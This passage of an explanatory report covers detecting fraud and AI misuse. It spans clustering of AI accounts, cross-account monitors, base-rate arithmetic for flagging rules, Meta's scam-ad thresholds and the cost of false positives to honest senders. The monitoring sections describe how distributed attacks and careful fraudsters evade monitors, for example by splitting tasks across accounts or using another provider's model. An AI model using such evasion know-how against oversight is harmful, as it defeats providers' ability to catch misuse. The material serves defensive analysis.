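Grouping by meaning also puts honest colleagues together. If thirty Tallybrook salespeople each used their own account to write about invoice matching, they could form a cluster much like the one that led to the bans. Anthropic therefore doesn't automatically ban accounts for appearing in a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't show what users intend or what they do outside the conversation. Clio also isn't suited to finding rare cases, such as a single fraudster with one account.

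Clio has helped Anthropic find honest users whom its classifiers wrongly flagged. Some were asking for help with résumés and job applications, which the classifiers may have flagged because they contain so much personal information. Tailored sales emails also contain facts about named people, so classifiers may wrongly flag some of them for the same reason, although the Clio study doesn't report on them.

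Anthropic used both methods, together with its classifiers, to investigate the cases in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). In one case, scammers posed as hiring managers from real companies to get personal information from job seekers in Eastern Europe. They asked Claude to make their clumsy English sound like a native speaker's. The impersonation could have justified a ban, but the language editing alone couldn't have, because honest recruiters make the same request every day. Anthropic didn't confirm whether the scammers deceived anyone.

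### Campaigns split into innocent-looking pieces

Clio can show a pattern after the event, but to stop a campaign, a provider has to connect the accounts while they are still active. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to do this. It gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model is used to check whether the most suspicious ones belong to a single attack. About 99% of requests pass with almost no delay.

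The team tested it on hacking tasks that a controlling program had split among several accounts, mixed with ordinary coding and web conversations.

| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
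| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Connecting the accounts clearly helped, but both monitors did worse when there was more honest traffic. A large provider probably has far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one. The method also works only if the pieces look at least slightly suspicious. A hacking task split into ten parts may still mention passwords or network scans, but Countwell's emails split among ten accounts would look like ten small sales jobs, with little suspicion to add up.

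*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines what a provider could learn from requests alone about groups of accounts that secretly copy a model by collecting its answers. Its main conclusion is that a provider can notice a campaign only when the accounts' requests look more unusual than those of any honest group active that week. Honest users often form unusual-looking groups, for example when a company's software sends templated prompts from several accounts. In one test, honest customers running a standard mathematics test on the model set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as the copiers did.

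A short calculation shows how much this matters for sales emails. Suppose an honest team's requests are statistically identical to a fraudulent campaign's. Let *π* be the share of weeks in which such a team is active, *α* the highest share of fraud-free weeks in which the provider will accept a false alarm, and *p* the chance that the monitor reacts to these requests. The monitor can't tell the two groups apart, so *p* is the same for both. The honest team alone causes false alarms in a share *πp* of weeks, which means that *πp* can't exceed *α*, and therefore

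*p* ≤ *α* / *π*.

If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks and the honest team is active in half of all weeks, the monitor can catch the fraud in at most 2% of the weeks in which it happens. If honest teams are active every week, as sales teams are, the limit is 1%. A better model wouldn't raise these limits, because the provider would need other information that differs between the two groups.

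Payment, network and device data can link some accounts to a campaign. When Khilar assumed that a provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. That result is optimistic because the test also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and had ideal alarm settings. It still suggests that confirming some fraudulent accounts through other data could expose most of the rest.

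A monitor also has to warn at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In one transcript, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The benchmark counts a first warning between messages 25 and 68 as timely. An earlier warning would interrupt the agent before it had done anything harmful, and a later one couldn't prevent the theft.

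The better monitors were good at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. For tasks the attacker had split into steps, they ranked a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at timing its first warning in these split tasks. If Countwell used the model only for drafting, the provider would see message 14 and nothing after it.

### Two requests for 5,000 emails

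Suppose Tallybrook and Countwell each open an account, upload a list of 5,000 shop owners with one public fact about each, and ask for a separate email to every owner. The first step of hierarchical summarization might produce this for Dana's email:

> The user asked for a sales email to the owner of a bakery that recently opened a second shop. The email offers a free trial of invoice-matching software and invites the owner to connect a bank account. The assistant wrote the email.

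The summary of Martin's email would be the same except for the bicycle shop and its new workshop. The report on each account would describe 5,000 sales emails for one accounting product and perhaps note a risk of unsolicited bulk mail. Both accounts would probably get the same harm tier, and a reviewer who opened the cited interactions would find equally polite emails. Anthropic's threat investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, but both of these accounts start with a spike.

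The reports could differ in what else the accounts contain.

| Other work in the account | Tallybrook | Careless Countwell | Careful Countwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Fixes to the invoice-matching code | A copy of a bank's login page | None |
| Sender | A persona for the sales agent, "Owen Pryce" | A persona and a forged passport for "Helen Marsh" | A persona for "Helen Marsh" |
| Replies | Questions about prices and features | Questions about missing money | None |
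| Records | Customer support notes | Stolen passwords and account balances | None |

Careless Countwell would be easy to identify from a report on the whole account, even though each of its emails looks harmless. Hierarchical summarization is most useful in cases like this. It also fits OpenAI's (2025) stated focus on patterns of behavior rather than isolated interactions.

A careful Countwell would build its login page with another company's model and never paste in a reply, so its account would contain only sales emails. Tallybrook's account might too, if its programmers use a different model from its sales staff. A reviewer therefore can't treat an account as suspicious just because it contains only sales emails, and would learn more by opening the link in the drafts or asking the customer for more information.

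### Leads from other companies

Other companies see the parts of a campaign that the AI provider misses. After banning a group of accounts that wrote messages for a romance-baiting scam, OpenAI shared its findings with other companies. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, investigated and reported that the activity seemed to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia. Other companies also send leads to AI providers. OpenAI banned another group of accounts acting on a lead from Meta, and the Cambodian case of July 2026 began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic also shares intelligence with authorities and other companies.

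A lead could settle the case of careful Countwell. Martin's bank might trace the theft to the false login page and pass the web address to the AI provider. If the provider still had its stored drafts, it could search them for that address, find Countwell's account and close it. It would also have the names of the other 4,999 shop owners, which neither Martin nor his bank has. Someone could then warn them, if the law allowed the provider to share the list.

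The most useful leads are those the recipient can check. When OpenAI found web addresses for malicious software in code from suspected North Korean hackers, it removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. Several security companies now detect the files. A link to a fake bank page is similarly easy to confirm. It is harder to confirm a message saying that Tallybrook "looks like a scam", and if several companies acted on it without checking, they would all repeat any mistake the first company made. The published cases are successes, so they can't show how often leads point to honest businesses.

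### The privacy cost of looking closer

A provider can search old drafts and connect accounts only if it keeps the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so the company can't check each interaction and immediately delete it. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5.

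Many business customers, especially those in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Banks and law firms have rules about who may see their clients' information. Even Tallybrook's sales prompts would contain its contact list and perhaps its prices. The shop owners have an interest too. Dana, for example, never agreed to let an AI company's staff read about her bakery.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise that it would introduce in stages from the fall. Eligible customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems check it for signs of serious misuse. The systems send any warnings to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

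This arrangement suits a bank that fears a thief has stolen its login details. It would fail if the customer were Countwell, because the fraudsters would receive the warning and learn what to change. A provider can safely hand over the review only to customers it has good reason to trust, so offering customers more privacy requires knowing more about who they are.

### Asking customers to prove who they are

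A provider could ask any customer who asks for 5,000 emails to strangers for a registered company name, proof that it controls the domain the emails link to, and the source of its contact list. Simple checks like these expose some frauds. The fake law firms in OpenAI's February 2026 report showed no sign of being licensed to practice law, gave street addresses that didn't seem to exist, and sent clients to messaging apps.

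Uploaded documents would prove little, since the people behind the fake law firms used ChatGPT to make bar association cards and attorney registration records. A provider would have to check with the body that issues the document. Even that wouldn't stop a Countwell with a registered company, or criminals who use someone else's verified account. Anthropic describes an attacker who stole a company's API key, the code that lets software use a model at the company's expense, and used it for about three weeks. The attacker's requests would have seemed to come from a legitimate customer.

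Verification also takes time, and a sole trader may have few documents to show. It would be excessive for a bakery that wants help with a newsletter. It is much easier to justify when a customer wants to send thousands of strangers a link that asks for a bank login, a password or a payment, since few honest campaigns do this and the possible losses are large. The provider should then check the link's destination as well as the company's name. Tallybrook could name the licensed service that connects to its customers' banks, and the provider could confirm this with the regulator and the service itself. Countwell would have to invent a partner or falsely name a real one, and the same two inquiries would probably reveal either lie.

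## How many honest businesses a rule would flag

A provider that asks bulk senders for documents will ask far more honest businesses like Tallybrook than fraudulent ones like Countwell, because most businesses are honest. For the same reason, any rule that flags senders can flag many more honest businesses than fraudulent ones, even if the rule looks accurate.

### A volume limit for a million accounts

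The numbers in this example are assumptions. A mailbox provider has 1,000,000 sending accounts, and fraudsters run 1,000 of them. Its volume limit flags 60% of the fraudulent accounts and 2% of the honest ones. The limit therefore flags 600 fraudulent accounts and 19,980 honest ones, or about 33 honest accounts for every fraudulent one. Of the 20,580 flagged accounts, 2.9% are fraudulent.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. It is simplest with odds, which here means the number of fraudulent accounts divided by the number of honest ones:

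odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (share of frauds flagged ÷ share of honest accounts flagged)

The odds of fraud before the flag are 1 to 999. The part in parentheses, called the likelihood ratio, is 60% ÷ 2%, or 30. The odds after the flag are therefore 30 to 999, or about 1 to 33. The flag is evidence of fraud because it raises the odds thirtyfold, but fraud is so rare that a flagged account is still very probably honest.

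Fraudsters can also spread their sending over more accounts. If the limit then catches only 10% of the fraudulent accounts, it flags 100 of them and the same 19,980 honest ones, and precision falls to 0.5%. (Splitting would also add to the number of fraudulent accounts, which this calculation ignores.)

Precision depends just as much on where the provider applies the limit. The table uses the original rates of 60% and 2% and varies only how common fraud is among the million accounts.

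| Fraudulent accounts | Frauds flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 19,998 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 600 | 19,980 | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 6,000 | 19,800 | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 77% |

The number of honest businesses flagged hardly changes from row to row. A provider that reports 77% precision may be flagging honest senders at exactly the same rate as one with 0.3%.

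Real base rates of fraud are hard to establish, partly because measuring them requires a detector, and detectors make mistakes. In an internal document that Reuters obtained, Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods (the Reuters reports are reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this estimate was too broad and included many legitimate ads. A senior executive later put the share at 3% to 4%, according to Oakes (2026), in *If you make $5bn a year from scam ads*. These figures are shares of revenue, and the share of advertisers who are fraudulent could be quite different.

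A detector's scores can mislead in the same way if its developers trained it on data with a different share of fraud than real traffic has. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for correcting a score when the base rate changes, provided that fraudulent and honest cases each look the same as before. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest accounts gives a new account a 95% chance of fraud, or odds of 19 to 1. If one in 1,000 accounts in real traffic is fraudulent, the corrected odds are 19 to 999, or about a 1.9% chance of fraud.

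### Alarms that staff learn to ignore

Axelsson (1999) made the argument well known in computer security with *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detection means searching a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. Axelsson argued that the rate of false alarms is the limiting factor for such a system, whereas researchers had concentrated on catching more intrusions.

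If a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so that about 20 records in a million are signs of an intrusion. If a detector caught all of them and raised a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson said that he had assumed these quantities, but his conclusion holds for any similarly rare event.

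He also expected that after frequent false alarms, the person on duty would learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. He noted that burglars exploit a similar habit, since the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. A reviewer at a mailbox provider who opened 33 honest newsletters for every scam might well start clearing accounts without reading their emails.

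Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to Axelsson's argument and urged researchers to study false positives as closely as real attacks. For the volume limit, that would mean identifying the 19,980 honest senders. If half of them were long-established retailers with confirmed sign-ups, the provider could exempt such senders and nearly double its precision, though it would have to watch for thieves taking over those accounts.

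### Adding a second check

The provider could instead examine the 20,580 flagged accounts more closely, for example by opening the links in their messages on an isolated computer. Suppose this second check also flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts in that group and 1% of the honest ones. That would leave 540 fraudulent accounts and about 200 honest ones, a precision of 73%.

Despite the improvement, the two checks together miss 460 of the 1,000 frauds. The volume limit never flagged 400 of these, so no later check can catch them. If fraudsters split their sending so that the limit flags only 100 of their accounts, the link check leaves 90 fraudulent and 200 honest accounts flagged. Precision drops to 31%, and 91% of the frauds go undetected.

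Checking the links of all one million accounts would find 900 frauds, but would also flag 9,990 honest accounts and take nearly 50 times as much work. Screening in two stages makes sense when the better check is too slow or expensive to use on every account.

The 73% is correct only if the rates of 90% and 1% describe accounts that the limit has already flagged. A provider that measured them on a random sample of all accounts would be assuming that heavy senders fail the link check as often as light senders, both among honest accounts and among fraudulent ones. Statisticians call this assumption conditional independence, and it often fails in practice. Heavy senders are mostly marketers, whose links tend to pass through tracking services, and a scanner may flag those links more often than a dentist's link to an appointment page.

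| What the second check does | Frauds left | Honest accounts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 90% of flagged frauds and 1% of flagged honest accounts | 540 | 200 | 73% |
| Confirms 90% and 5% | 540 | 999 | 35% |
| Counts the same messages again | 600 | 19,980 | 2.9% |

The last row is the extreme case. Suppose the second check counts messages per week instead of per day and, on its own, also flags 60% of frauds and 2% of honest accounts. Someone who treated the two counts as independent would multiply the likelihood ratios, 30 × 30, and expect a precision of 47%. But if the same accounts exceed both limits, the weekly count rules out none of them and precision stays at 2.9%. A provider can make this mistake without noticing if it counts "high volume", "many similar messages" and "rapid growth" as three separate warnings about one newsletter.

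### When blocking is worth the mistakes

Whether 73% is enough to block an account depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the account is fraudulent, *C_FP* the cost of blocking an honest account and *C_FN* the cost of leaving a fraudulent one alone. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_FP*, and leaving the account alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C_FN*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

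(1 − *p*) × *C_FP* ≤ *p* × *C_FN*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *C_FP* / (*C_FP* + *C_FN*).

Elkan's paper is the usual reference for this threshold. Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) adds that base rates and the harm from errors are interchangeable, so doubling the number of frauds has the same effect on the decision as doubling the harm each one does.

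Suppose that blocking an honest business costs it $1,000 and that a fraudster who isn't blocked takes $4,000 from victims. These amounts are also invented, and real losses vary enormously. The threshold for blocking is then a fraud probability of 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%. Accounts flagged by the volume limit have a 2.9% probability of fraud, far below the threshold. Blocking all 20,580 of them would cost honest businesses about $20 million and prevent $2.4 million of fraud. After the link check, the probability is 73%, well above the threshold. Blocking the 740 accounts still flagged would cost honest businesses about $200,000 and prevent $2.16 million of fraud.

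If each fraudster took $50,000 instead, the threshold would fall to just under 2%, and blocking everyone over the volume limit would be better than doing nothing, even though 97% of the blocked senders would be honest. Adding the link check would be better still, because it would spare 19,780 honest businesses, saving almost $20 million, and let 60 more frauds through, losing $3 million. Skipping the check would be worthwhile only if a missed fraud cost more than about 330 times as much as a wrongful block.

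Blocking people who are probably honest can be reasonable when the block is mild. In Elkan's example, a card company loses $20 in goodwill when it refuses a legitimate purchase, gains $20 when it refuses a fraudulent one, and earns 2% on legitimate purchases it approves. It should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud reaches about 4%. The customer can usually resolve the refusal with a phone call, but a florist who loses her email account the week before Mother's Day has no such quick fix, so *C_FP* is much larger for her.

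Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A platform might count the fees it loses by banning a fraudster as a cost of enforcement, as it would for an honest customer. That may be correct for the platform's own accounts, but anyone who also cares about the victims has to subtract from that cost the money the fraudster would have taken.

### Meta's 95% threshold

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing internal company documents, that Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising, but they had to pay more to win Meta's ad auctions. Meta called these higher prices "penalty bids".

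If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense when banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudulent one in place. Among 100 advertisers who each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, the rule would leave about 90 fraudsters in business to protect about ten honest companies. It's hard to justify this with realistic estimates of the two harms if victims' losses count in full.

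How lenient Meta's 95% threshold was also depends on how accurate its scores were. A company can check its scores by counting how many of the advertisers who scored 95% turned out to be fraudulent. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common, simple classifier, tends to give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. If Meta's scores were too high, its threshold was less lenient than it seems, and if they were too low, it was more lenient.

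Other documents suggest that lost revenue affected the decision. In one from February 2025, the team vetting questionable advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million in half a year. That limit counted revenue from scam ads as well as from "benign" ads blocked by mistake, so even a crackdown with no mistakes could have exceeded it. The $135 million is about 4% of the roughly $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the ads it considered most likely to be scams. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

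Repeated flags didn't necessarily lead to a ban either. According to a 2024 document, a small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud seven times before facing a block, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes. If eight flags were independent, and each were only five times as common among fraudsters as among honest advertisers, they would raise the odds of fraud from 1:999 to about 391:1. But flags may not be independent, since an honest mortgage broker's ads can keep triggering the same classifier, so some patience is defensible. A higher limit for customers who spend more is much harder to defend, because their frauds can reach more people.

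Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted view of its work. Stone says penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue afterward. Meta's *Wzmacniamy w Polsce ochronę przed oszustwami* (2026) calls the Reuters reports unreliable. It also says a recent campaign against the company, which drew on those reports, leaves out the measures that followed the internal research. None of these replies specifically denies the 95% threshold, though the threshold may have changed since.

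Two lawsuits repeat the allegation but add little evidence, because they rely on the same reporting. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) describes a complaint by the Consumer Federation of America that cites both the threshold and the penalty bids. CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* covers a similar suit, which also alleges that fraudulent ads crowd the auctions and raise costs for honest small businesses. Meta says it will fight that suit. The European Commission did its own investigation and announced a preliminary finding on December 3, 2026 that Meta had broken EU law in its handling of scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*.

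MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that, in another case, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Meta is right that this is impossible, since only a rule that flags everybody is certain to catch every fraud, but that doesn't help to choose between a threshold of 95% and one of 70%.

### Responses short of a ban

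Penalty bids and several other responses harm a wrongly suspected business less than a ban does. The same formula works for each, with *C_FP* as the response's cost to an honest business and *C_FN* as the loss the response prevents. The dollar amounts below are again assumptions.

| Response | Cost to an honest business | Loss prevented if fraudulent | Better than nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
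| Block the account | $1,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| Warn recipients | $40 | $400 | 9.1% |
| Slow its sending | $50 | $800 | 5.9% |
| Ask for verification | $25 | $1,000 | 2.4% |

With these costs, the volume limit's 2.9% precision is high enough to justify asking for verification, but no other response. If fraudsters split their sending and precision drops to 0.5%, even asking for verification isn't justified. At 73% precision, every response is better than doing nothing, and blocking prevents the most harm.

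A ban requires more certainty when a milder option is available, because it has to be better than that option and not just better than doing nothing. Here, the option of verifying advertisers raises the required certainty from 20% to about 25%. This partly justifies Meta's high threshold. But with these costs, a milder response that cost honest advertisers $50 each would have to prevent about 99% of the fraud by itself to raise the required certainty to 95%.

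Penalty bids are unlikely to be very effective, because fraudsters can often afford them. Suppose an honest shop makes $10 on a sale before paying for advertising. If the penalty raises its advertising cost per sale from $8 to $12, it has to stop advertising. A fake shop that keeps the customer's $100 and ships nothing can continue. According to Meta's documents, Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its top 200 advertisers, paid higher prices after Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta says it later cut ties with the company. Another drawback is that the platform profits from charging advertisers it suspects, whereas a mailbox provider earns nothing by delaying a suspicious sender's mail.

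A delay works only if the messages are held while someone investigates. Meta removes many flagged ads immediately, but those bought through its main Chinese agencies stayed up until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. This protected honest advertisers from automated mistakes, but according to one document it also gave scammers enough time to reach huge audiences. In a sample of Chinese accounts that had brought in $28 million from rule-breaking ads in a month, more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies for a similar problem in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. An email provider could deliver the first few hundred messages and hold the rest for a day while it checks the link,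 though this would do much more harm to a safety recall than to a newsletter.

Warnings leave the decision to the recipient, who may know things the provider doesn't. Meta (2026) describes a Messenger feature that warns users when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, such as a suspicious job offer, and then offers to have an AI system review the recent messages. An honest recruiter who triggers the warning can still keep the candidate if the candidate can confirm the job with the employer. But if the feature warned about every new contact, users would soon learn to ignore it, as with Axelsson's false alarms.

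Verification is a small burden on an honest business, and there is some evidence that it works. Meta's own tests found that verifying all advertisers cut scam ads immediately, by as much as 29%, in places that required it, such as Taiwan. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, including 96% for investment scams, but it also scans ads with its own AI system and runs a reporting website. Meta's systems showed more of the ads blocked in Taiwan to people in other countries, which offset part of the gain. Without verification, a banned advertiser can open a new account, so a ban may prevent much less than the $4,000 in the table.

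Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could lose it up to 4.8% of its revenue. It plans instead for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, with the rest coming from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop (Meta, 2026). When The Record asked why the goal wasn't 100%, the company said verification works best as part of a "risk-based approach". *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) lists advertiser verification among the further measures the Commission says Meta must take.

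Verifying the riskiest advertisers first is sensible, since the same number of requests finds more fraud where fraud is common. But the remaining 10% of revenue may come from a large share of all advertisers, because small ones spend little. New accounts are a poor candidate for exemption. According to Reuters, Meta concluded in 2022 that seven in ten newly active advertisers were pushing scams, banned items or goods it considered "low quality". Only some of those were frauds, and Stone said that Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. Even so, if a rule asked every new account for identification and a tenth of them were fraudulent, that share would be well above the 2.4% in the table, and the rule would not need to count messages.

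## What false positives cost legitimate businesses

The decision to block a sender depends partly on how much a mistaken block would cost an honest business. The calculations above use an assumed cost of $1,000 per mistake. Real costs are hard to measure because senders often can't see where their mail went and mailbox providers rarely explain their decisions.

A phishing warning on an honest newsletter is clearly a false positive, because it accuses the sender of fraud. But a provider may send a newsletter to the spam folder only because it expects recipients not to want it, and that prediction may be right. Most published estimates count mail that missed the inbox for any reason, so they don't measure how often filters mistake honest businesses for fraudulent ones.

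### A newsletter that lost its readers

*The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes what happened to Study Hall, a newsletter about journalism opportunities with some 50,000 subscribers, including the article's author, Gallagher. A few months after OutVoice, a four-employee payment platform for freelancers, bought the newsletter, its open rate fell from about 80% to 10%. Its emails were landing in spam folders, and some carried phishing alerts.

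At those rates, about 40,000 people opened a typical issue before the drop and about 5,000 afterward. Open rates are unreliable because Apple's mail software hides whether someone has opened an email, but that is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

OutVoice's cofounder, Issa Diao, never learned the cause, though he wondered whether it was a mention of a partner's contest or some affiliate marketing links. He filled out Google's appeal form and says he never got a clear answer. Salesforce's *Follow Deliverability Best Practices* explains that Google doesn't reply to these requests but adjusts its filter within two weeks if it agrees. A sender who sees no change can guess that Google disagreed but can't tell what to fix.

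Study Hall also asked subscribers to mark its emails as safe, but most never saw the request. Some probably assumed that the newsletter had closed or that hackers had taken it over. After three or four months, its emails began to reach inboxes again, though Diao could not identify why. Most subscribers had stayed, so the lasting damage may have been small.

Bouncer, which checks mailing lists for other companies, had more expertise, but thousands of its holiday sale emails still went to spam in 2024. It had changed its customer-management software that year, sent little email over the summer, and then promoted the sale to everyone on its list from unfamiliar servers. Revenue stayed flat during the campaign, its largest ever. Bouncer hired a specialist agency and was sending at its usual volume again after a few months, but full recovery took nearly a year.

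Both companies were caught in a feedback loop. Filters treat opens and clicks as evidence that people want a sender's mail, but people rarely open mail in their spam folders, so wrongly filtering a company's mail as spam makes it look unwanted.

Validity's *2023 Email Deliverability Benchmark* (2023) puts average revenue at about $0.10 per marketing email. At that rate, a florist whose Mother's Day email to 60,000 past customers went to spam would lose about $6,000. If a missed fraud still costs $4,000, the probability of fraud needed to justify blocking the florist rises from 20% to 60%. The loss could be smaller, because some customers would order anyway, or larger, because a Mother's Day email probably earns a florist more than an average email.

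### One in six marketing emails

Gallagher repeats the popular statistics that one in six legitimate marketing emails never reaches the inbox and that undelivered email may cost US businesses $60 billion a year. The one-in-six figure comes from Validity, which sells tools for getting email delivered. Its customers send their campaigns to test addresses as well as to subscribers, and Validity's software checks whether each test email arrived in the inbox, in the spam folder or not at all.

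The claim appears in the 2023 report and in Validity's *2025 Email Deliverability Benchmark* (2025). In its *2026 Email Deliverability Benchmark Report* (2026), the figure had improved to about one in eight.

| Year measured | Inbox | Spam folder | Missing | Missed the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84.8% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 1 in 6.6 |
| 2024 | 83.5% | 6.7% | 9.8% | 1 in 6.1 |
| 2025 | 87.2% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 1 in 7.8 |

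Sinch Mailgun reported in 2026 that nearly 18% of marketing emails miss the inbox (cited in Çıtak, 2026, *Nearly 18% of marketing emails never reach inboxes*).

Test addresses are an imperfect substitute for subscribers' addresses. Twilio's *How to use email seed list testing effectively* warns that nobody opens or clicks the test emails, so the accounts lack the history that filters rely on. An email that goes to spam in a test account might still reach a loyal customer's inbox, and one that reaches the test account's inbox might go to spam for a bored subscriber.

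Even a perfect count of undelivered email wouldn't measure false positives, because a test address can't show whether real recipients still want the mail. Microsoft still polls some of its users about this, as it did for the graymail study. According to Validity, about 25% of the votes on marketing emails are negative. In 2024, 24.4% of Validity's test emails to Microsoft addresses missed the inbox. The two figures may be similar by coincidence and may not describe the same emails. But if a quarter of marketing email is unwanted, a filter could in principle divert that much without any false positives.

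Some legitimate mail goes undelivered because of filter errors. Search Engine Journal's *Gmail Glitch Sending Newsletters To Spam, MailChimp Confirms* describes a problem at Gmail that sent many newsletters to spam. Gallagher adds that Gmail accidentally blocked some Outlook addresses in 2024. These incidents show that errors happen, but not how often.

Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists that several large mailbox providers probably use, reports a false-positive rate of 0.02%. Gallagher notes that this figure is hard to verify, and its meaning depends on whether it is a share of listings, honest senders or messages. In a 2025 experiment, sending three emails to Spamhaus's spamtraps was enough to get a legitimate mail server listed.

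### Where the $60 billion comes from

The second statistic comes from Mailtrap, which sells an email delivery service. It multiplied four numbers:

9.7 billion emails a day × $0.11 per email × 15.4% undelivered × 365 days ≈ $60 billion

Mailtrap puts the cost of undelivered email at more than $59.5 billion. The estimate assumes that 15.4% of emails miss the inbox, based on Validity's 2023 report, which found that 84.6% of test emails in the United States reached it. MediaPost's *The Cost Of Undelivered Email?* reported the total as a cost to US brands.

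The main mistake is that the calculation values every email at $0.11, which is what a marketing email earns. The 9.7 billion figure is meant to cover all email sent in the United States, including family letters, office mail, receipts and spam, so the calculation counts an undelivered note to a colleague as a lost sale.

The 9.7 billion figure is also doubtful. DemandSage gives the same number in a table credited to Statista, in which Ireland sends 8.4 billion emails a day and Austria 8.2 billion. That would be more than 1,500 emails a day for every person in Ireland, but fewer than 30 for every American.

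One possible explanation is that somebody misread a logarithmic scale. Talos' *Email & Spam Data* rates email volume on a scale where 10 means all the world's email and each point lower means a tenth as much. On that scale, 9.7 would be half the world's email and 8.4 about 2.5%. If this guess is right, the United States sent about 188 billion of the 376 billion emails a day that EmailTooltester gives for 2025, and Mailtrap's method would give an annual loss of about $1.2 trillion. Correcting the number of emails would make the result even less believable, because the method counts nearly all email as advertising.

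An undelivered advertisement isn't necessarily a lost sale either. The customer may visit the shop anyway, or buy from a competitor, which only moves the sale from one American business to another. Validity and Mailtrap both sell remedies for undelivered mail, so alarming figures help their business. Validity's measurements are still useful as delivery rates, but the $60 billion estimate deserves no weight.

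### Calls, texts and closed accounts

A scam warning on a phone call can drive a customer away before the business has explained why it called. KT's scam detector in South Korea has flagged ordinary billing calls, though its published figures don't show how often.

In Singapore, an honest shop's messages are labeled "Likely-SCAM" by default if it hasn't registered its sender name. The shop can at least find out why and register. Study Hall faced a similar accusation but was given no reason and no clear way to resolve it, which made the mistake much harder to correct.

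The number of account bans an AI provider later reverses doesn't measure how many were mistaken. Suppose a provider bans 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of their owners appeal, and it restores 250. It has reversed 5% of the appealed bans, or 0.25% of all bans. Neither percentage is the share of bans that were wrong, because many honest customers may switch to another model without appealing, and some fraudsters may appeal and win.

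A wrong decision also does more harm when the business can't switch providers. If an AI provider banned Tallybrook by mistake, it could probably have another model write its sales emails within days, though rebuilding "Owen Pryce" might take longer. But Tallybrook can't move Dana to a different mailbox provider. Gmail hosts 53.7% of the US addresses in Validity's 2025 data, so a mistake by Gmail's filter could cut a business off from about half its American customers.

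### Gmail and Republican email

Republicans have long accused Gmail of sending their campaign emails to spam for political reasons, which Google denies. The dispute is a good test of whether unequal filtering is evidence of error.

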